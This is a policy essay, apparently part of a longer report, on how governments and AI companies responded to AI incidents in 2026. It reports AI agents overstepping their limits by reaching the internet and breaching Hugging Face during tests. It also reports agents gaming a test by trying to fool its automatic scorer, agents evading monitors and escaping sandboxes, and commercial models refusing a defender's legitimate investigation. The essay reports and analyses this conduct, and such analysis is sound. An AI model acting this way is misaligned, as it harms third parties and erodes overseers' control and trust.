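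Later that month the White House reportedly did ask both companies to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had reviewed them (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the administration withdrew the request in October.

The institute got its access back after 17 days. At a four-month doubling time, AI's time horizon grows by only about 10% in that time. But both companies had released new models on 22 September, so the institute had missed the chance to find faults in them before the public could use them.

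Private evaluators also work on the companies' terms. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days of testing, under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

### Counting incidents and grading companies

If governance is falling behind, accidents might become more common. The AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. But if people used AI three times as much in 2024 as in 2023, incidents per use would have fallen by almost half. Journalists may also have become more interested in AI failures, or companies may have become better at hiding them.

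Counts depend even more on what people decide to include. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general said 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had gone beyond acceptable bounds. Both counts could be accurate, because opening a forbidden file and breaking into another company's computers both exceed an agent's permissions.

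Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, says in Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn* that incident reports remain hard to compare without common standards. Rates would also help. Anthropic's figure of one blocked action in 47,000 is more informative than a total because anyone can see whether it rises as the company runs more agents. It would be even more useful if other companies blocked actions for the same reasons.

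Some organisations grade the developers instead. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute published an expert panel's grades for seven companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C, and no company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates how companies manage risks, also put Anthropic first that year, with 35%, and rated no company better than "weak".

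The two organisations agree that the companies are poorly prepared, but their assessments aren't fully independent, because both rely heavily on what companies publish. A company can therefore improve its grade by writing better documents. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, so it might favour harsh criteria.

Nobody has yet shown that companies with better grades have fewer serious incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI had the best grades in 2025, and both had agents break into other organisations' computers in 2026. These incidents don't prove the grades wrong, because the two companies run some of the most capable agents and may report more of their failures.

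### When governments were fast enough

Governments sometimes act quickly. Britain announced its institute in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. In April 2026 the institute published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries. Governments can create a research body quickly because it doesn't need power over anyone, but that lack of power is also its main limitation.

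Regulators can respond to AI faster by applying existing laws than by waiting for new ones. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice. Less than three weeks later, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law restricting calls with artificial voices covered AI-generated voices too. Italy's privacy regulator used the EU's data protection law, adopted in 2016, to block ChatGPT four months after its release. OpenAI restored the service about a month later with clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

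These laws lasted because they define a harm or a duty with little reference to how a machine works. The AI Act is more specific in places. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, after two years developers could match a model trained at that threshold with about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, well below it. The drafters anticipated this and let the Commission change the threshold without a new law, but officials still have to notice when it is out of date.

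Companies can't always tell what broad rules require. Such rules also work better for familiar harms, such as deception and misuse of personal data, than for new ones. For example, no law from 1991 specifies what a company should do when its own AI agents resist supervision.

Slow adoption can also give governments time, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*. The United States Census Bureau found that the share of American firms using AI rose from just under 4% in September 2023 to about 9% in the second quarter of 2025. At that rate the share doubles about every 16 months, which is four times as long as the recent doubling time for the time horizon. If the effects on jobs depend on how many firms use AI, a two-year law on employment would have to allow for one and a half doublings instead of six.

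Slow adoption gives a labour ministry years to prepare, but it gives no extra time to an agency responsible for frontier developers' laboratories, because AI can be dangerous inside the company that develops it. The agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 did so during tests and training, before any customer had adopted the models involved.

Rushing can do harm too. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, about a third of apps left Google's app store and the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the missing apps may have been misusing personal data, so their loss wasn't entirely bad. This is the same law that let Italy act so quickly, which suggests that a durable general rule can still be burdensome.

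Colorado passed a law on AI discrimination in May 2024, then postponed its start from February to June 2026 because of doubts that it was workable. Passing a law quickly and then delaying it gains little time, and companies may have spent money preparing for rules that change.

Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* argues that AI restrictions would deprive law-abiding people of many of AI's benefits, while criminals would carry on as before. This is a good argument against restricting ordinary uses of AI, but a weaker one against supervising frontier developers, who are few, well known and mostly willing to obey the law. State legislatures considered nearly 650 AI bills in 2024, and the essay predicted several hundred more in 2025, but these counts are a poor measure of the burden because most bills never become law.

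### Knowledge, power, enforcement and will

A government that is behind may be missing any of several things, and a faster legislature would supply only some of them.

A surprising amount is known about how fast AI is improving, but few people have access to that knowledge. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and studied unreleased models and data on their training. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language report, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very unsure of that number.

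Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers move faster. As a result, the public and most governments have to trust METR's judgement.

The finding matters because Anthropic has its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and in July it judged that it was still below that threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Cotra thinks Anthropic has now crossed it. METR took 11 weeks to reach its estimate, less time than one doubling, so an outside body with enough access can keep up. Few outsiders get that much access, and a company can stop providing it.

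Legal power varies much more from place to place. The European Commission can now demand information from makers of general-purpose models and fine them, whereas Britain's institute can only request information. The US federal government has relied mostly on voluntary agreements, but President Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times. California's lawsuit against OpenAI will help show how much a state can do.

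Enforcement is weak even where the law is strong. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a model maker's worldwide annual revenue, which would have been about $600 million for OpenAI at the end of 2025. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI was earning every 26 minutes. But a large fine deters only companies that expect to be caught. The European Commission could not fine model makers until August 2026, and companies whose models were already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*, by Satariano and Kang, also reports enforcement delays in Europe.

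Political will is often what governance lacks most. The same American administration that rejected binding safety rules took only weeks to reverse its policy on British testing. American healthcare has the same problem as voting methods. Arena Magazine observes that people have had creative ideas for reforming healthcare for decades, but politics is the obstacle.

Some of the reluctance is reasonable. According to an overview on Mondaq, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from that law while lobbying for regulation. Andreessen had the same worry.

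Britain is the clearest case of a government that lacks the will to act, because it already has the experts and knows what power they lack. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee asked the government to give the institute a basis in law, and even OpenAI said the institute should be central to any new system of rules. Mondaq notes that the government had been hinting at an AI bill for some time without publishing a consultation. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised the institute another £120 million in October. In November the institute still could not make a company hand over a model.

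## How companies and governments responded to the events of 2026

Because governments had so little power to compel frontier developers, they depended on how the companies behaved when their systems went wrong. Such failures happened several times in 2026, and the cases test all four tasks of wise management under pressure.

A single case can show that something is possible and how it came about, but not how often it happens. About 700 AI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face in July. They ran in the same tests and copied one another, so they are closer to one observation than to 700. Known cases are also a biased sample, because a company that searches its records finds more incidents than one that doesn't. Nobody can rerun the events of July to see whether a different decision would have prevented the attack.

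### The July breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the tests on a closed system, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. Without being told to, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another, reached the internet and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data. In its technical report, OpenAI describes this as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and says the agents were trying to do well in the test.

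The report's dates, together with those in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), show what people at each company knew:

| Date in 2026 | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Monitoring software raised an alert, and OpenAI's on-call staff traced it to a test but advised that the test need not stop |
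| 5 July | OpenAI found unauthorised changes to an internal service and took it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests after making repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI found the connection, told Hugging Face and stopped the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

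Hugging Face noticed the attack within days, using AI to pick out the important signals from its security records. It then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 events, and says they did in hours what would usually take days. Although the company is judging its own performance, this is one of the better real examples of AI helping people notice a danger.

The commercial AI models that Hugging Face tried first refused to help, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face finished the investigation with an open-weight model on its own computers. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that restrictions on AI can hinder defenders. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards. Companies could reduce the problem by approving trusted defenders before an emergency.

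OpenAI had much more warning, because one of its teams had seen the forbidden messages and internet access about 46 days before the breach. But even in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand why the messages mattered. On 17 July, OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were involved, and it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data.

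The decision on 27 June not to stop the test looks worse now than it may have looked then. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats it as one of several missed chances, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Judging the staff fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. Stopping that one test might also have achieved little, because when OpenAI did stop its tests for two days of repairs, agents got back onto the internet the day after testing resumed. The decision to resume is harder to defend than the decision not to stop, because by then staff knew that something had gone seriously wrong.

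### What the investigators were allowed to see

OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity. Greenblatt's own summary of the findings (2026), under the same title, attributes only about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

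OpenAI writes that the agents were searching online for solutions to the test, but METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, often because their assigned task was impossible. Hiding the answers better would help a good deal if OpenAI is right, but if METR is right, it would be more useful to remove impossible tasks and reward agents for admitting failure.

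METR's investigation had narrow terms. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how well it had responded or whether its planned fixes would work. They also had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledges that while editing the report, it considered that the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

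A reader of the summary on the LessWrong forum, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. He wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has in plane crashes, and wanted the law to require this if companies won't offer it. The comparison is a good one, since crash investigations helped make flying safe, but they also take a long time. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests shorter ones to establish the basic facts sooner.

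OpenAI's own investigation found two causes that it could correct. Its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, which made cheating more common. OpenAI also hadn't used the automated review from its products in these tests, where its least restrained models were working. That review would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. By 25 July, the company had stopped all training and use of the research model that was mainly responsible.

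Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before anyone knew its source. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A lack of malicious intent doesn't settle who should pay for the damage. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked the company to preserve documents.

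In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. The attack shows that agents can organise an attack nobody asked for, which some people had regarded as science fiction. But one case can't show whether the next failure will come with a warning.

### Eighty-four days in Australia

On 18 June, an AI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government received notice on 10 September, 84 days later. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 60% in that time.

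Other companies' tests had gone wrong too. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured evaluations, the earliest in April. Meta also said that one of its models had hacked real systems during testing. The known delays vary a great deal:

| Incident | When it happened | Who learned of it, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---:|
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | From 11 July | Hugging Face learned the source on 20 July | 9 days |
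| An agent accesses the Medicare portal | 18 June | Australia's government received notice on 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | The public learned on 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| An OpenAI research model reaches the internet | 20 September | The public learned by 25 September | 5 days or less |

Each total combines the time a company takes to discover an incident with the time it takes to tell anyone. Better monitoring speeds up discovery, but a legal deadline speeds up only disclosure, because the deadlines in California and New York can't start before the company knows that something has happened. A strict deadline might even delay discovery, if companies became reluctant to search old records for incidents they would have to report.

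*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The number reflects badly on OpenAI's earlier monitoring, but the company deserves credit for looking. Governments would discourage such reviews if they punished companies as harshly for incidents they uncovered themselves as for incidents they hid.

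### A pledge to pause, and actual pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new version of its safety policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This follows the logic of an assurance game, in which a player who holds back is worse off if the others don't. But it also lets Anthropic continue when the race is close, which is when Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the most danger.

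Anthropic nevertheless paused some work later that year. In a post on 31 August, it said it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The removal of the pledge was therefore a poor guide to how Anthropic would respond to a concrete failure, though it may be a better guide to how the company would handle a danger that hadn't yet caused one.

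OpenAI held back its AI development more than once. In one case, it stopped some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: the Hugging Face breach, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the highest cybersecurity danger level in the company's own rules.

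OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. On 20 September, another research model escaped and gained limited access to the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. The Associated Press connected this pause with earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites, but OpenAI attributed it to the escape.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, but did not announce this until 23 October. During those three weeks, a competitor that was holding back because it thought OpenAI was still paused would have been mistaken. A company that wants its restraint to encourage others would need to announce the end of a pause as promptly as the beginning.

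During the pause, OpenAI moved its most sensitive training to offline systems and set teams of AI agents to try to escape from them. The agents succeeded several times, and engineers repaired the weaknesses they had exploited. One was a flaw in a data compression tool that many other companies use, so the exercise improved security outside OpenAI too. AI had helped people correct a problem that AI caused, but OpenAI set the test, judged the results and decided when to resume. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether they could have found a more difficult one.

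The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If time horizons double every four months, a rival that carried on would increase its own by about 15% in that time. A short pause therefore puts a company only slightly behind, so it is easier to take but weaker evidence that the company would accept a long one.

The best evidence of costly restraint is OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company acted before customers were exposed and gave up at least some revenue. But it could still sell GPT-6 Astra, so shelving the release didn't leave it without a new product.

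By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for every stage from research to public release, and a procedure for disclosing incidents. How well these work will depend partly on whether OpenAI follows them the next time they conflict with a deadline.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. According to the news agency ANI, he called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right".

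ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. Meta's delay shows that a company can hold back without an agreement, but not that every company would, especially one that had fallen behind. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded more worried by 22 November, when he wrote that researchers would have to depart from the "default path" to keep people in control.

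Companies agreed most readily to the proposal that each could carry out alone, and OpenAI had already tried a version of it. METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside the company from 21 July to 11 August, with access to its code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

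The pilot is good evidence that outsiders can find faults a company has missed, but it gives less reason to expect that the public will learn about them. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Companies fear that evaluators might carry secrets to competitors. An evaluator could avoid most of that risk by publishing a few standard facts, such as whether training had stopped, whether the company had repaired each serious fault and whether anyone had checked the repairs.

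Coordinating the pace itself is much harder. Rivals that agree to produce less usually break American competition law, because cartels raise prices that way. AI companies might therefore need an exemption. The Federal Trade Commission's chairman distrusts such exemptions, with good reason, because companies could use them to shut out newcomers.

Congress or a regulator could reduce this risk by writing the limits itself. A narrow exemption might let companies share information about dangerous faults and agree on the tests a model must pass, but forbid them to discuss prices, customers or new entrants. The exemption could have an expiry date, as MacAskill recommends for major new laws. Some risk of collusion would remain, but officials should compare it with the risk of an unrestrained race as well as with ideal competition.

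### The White House accord

President Trump has argued against slowing down. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in Shenzhen in November he opposed any "globalist regulation" that would stifle superintelligence, his administration's name for AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it".

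The case for this position is reasonable. Delay has drawbacks, and Hugging Face could analyse the attack so quickly because capable AI was available to defenders. A country that slows down alone may also lose influence over how others use the technology. But these are stronger arguments against broad limits on AI than against closer supervision of a few laboratories. Requiring OpenAI to apply its existing monitoring to its riskiest tests would have had almost no downside for the public.

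On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit noted that it is voluntary and that nobody can enforce it in court.

The accord brought together companies that disagreed about whether to slow down, and it did so faster than any statute could have. Employees can also cite it when they ask for more safety funding. But none of its three commitments limits the speed of development, and a company can follow the procedures while taking the same risks, because an auditor can report how often a board committee met without knowing whether it ever stopped anything.

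Anthropic's February decision shows how voluntary terms can weaken as competition tightens. A company may keep its word for years, then change its policy just before the promise would become burdensome. The accord would bind companies more firmly if auditors published their findings, companies had to give notice before leaving, and government contracts depended on compliance. Tying contracts to compliance would give the federal government some of the leverage that the NIH had over biologists in 1976.

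### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". After Trump met Xi Jinping later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

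The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, set out its aims before the presidents met again in Shenzhen. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the two sides wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and create a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. These aims are modest, and none requires either country to give up an advantage. That makes agreement easier, but such an agreement would do little to persuade a government to stop racing if it expects to win.

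The incident channel could be the most useful part. If AI agents from one country attacked a hospital or power station in the other, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis for similar reasons. But a government can only explain an attack it knows about, so companies would need to report incidents to governments much faster. In July, OpenAI didn't realise for nine days that its own agents had attacked another American company, and Australia's government waited 84 days for notice.

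Trump and Xi did meet in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. It isn't clear whether officials held their separate dialogue by the end of November as planned.

Even an unwritten understanding is some progress. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding seems to cover much more, but its meaning is less certain. For example, an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but may have no real chance to reject it. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions must remain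 in human hands. Neither country has shown how the other could check that it is keeping to the understanding.

### What the new Congress can do

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, according to *Democrats win the US House and Senate*, an Associated Press report carried by WSVN. The new members take their seats in January 2027. The report attributes the result to anger about high prices, the war with Iran and government corruption, so the result is weak evidence that voters want stricter AI rules.

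Some Democrats want to go much further than disclosure. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded to Wang's essay by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, and said this couldn't wait until 2027. She was speaking for herself, and Democrats who agree that AI needs rules may not agree on a pause.

A pause is unlikely while Trump opposes one, because Democrats would need Republican votes to override his veto. Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026) gave Democrats 54 Senate seats the morning after the election, with two races undecided. Even with 56, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills need to get past a filibuster, and 11 to reach the two-thirds majority that overrides a veto. In the House, two-thirds is 290 members. Democrats were on course for their largest House majority since 2008, when they won 257 seats,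 but even 257 would be 33 short.

Trump promised to veto Democratic legislation, though he also said he was open to working with the new majority on good ideas. A bill he might sign would probably resemble measures his administration has already accepted, such as outside auditors and reports of security incidents. Turning parts of the accord into law would make them enforceable without requiring him to accept a slowdown. Republican support is also conceivable, since Republican-led Alabama was the first state known to have subpoenaed OpenAI over the breach.

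Congress can investigate without the president's signature. Party leaders have promised many investigations, mostly of Trump's administration and his family's finances, which will leave them less time for AI. A committee could still require OpenAI to say how many alerts like the one on 27 June its staff had dismissed, and ask an independent engineer to check whether the repairs work. The terms METR accepted in July covered neither question.
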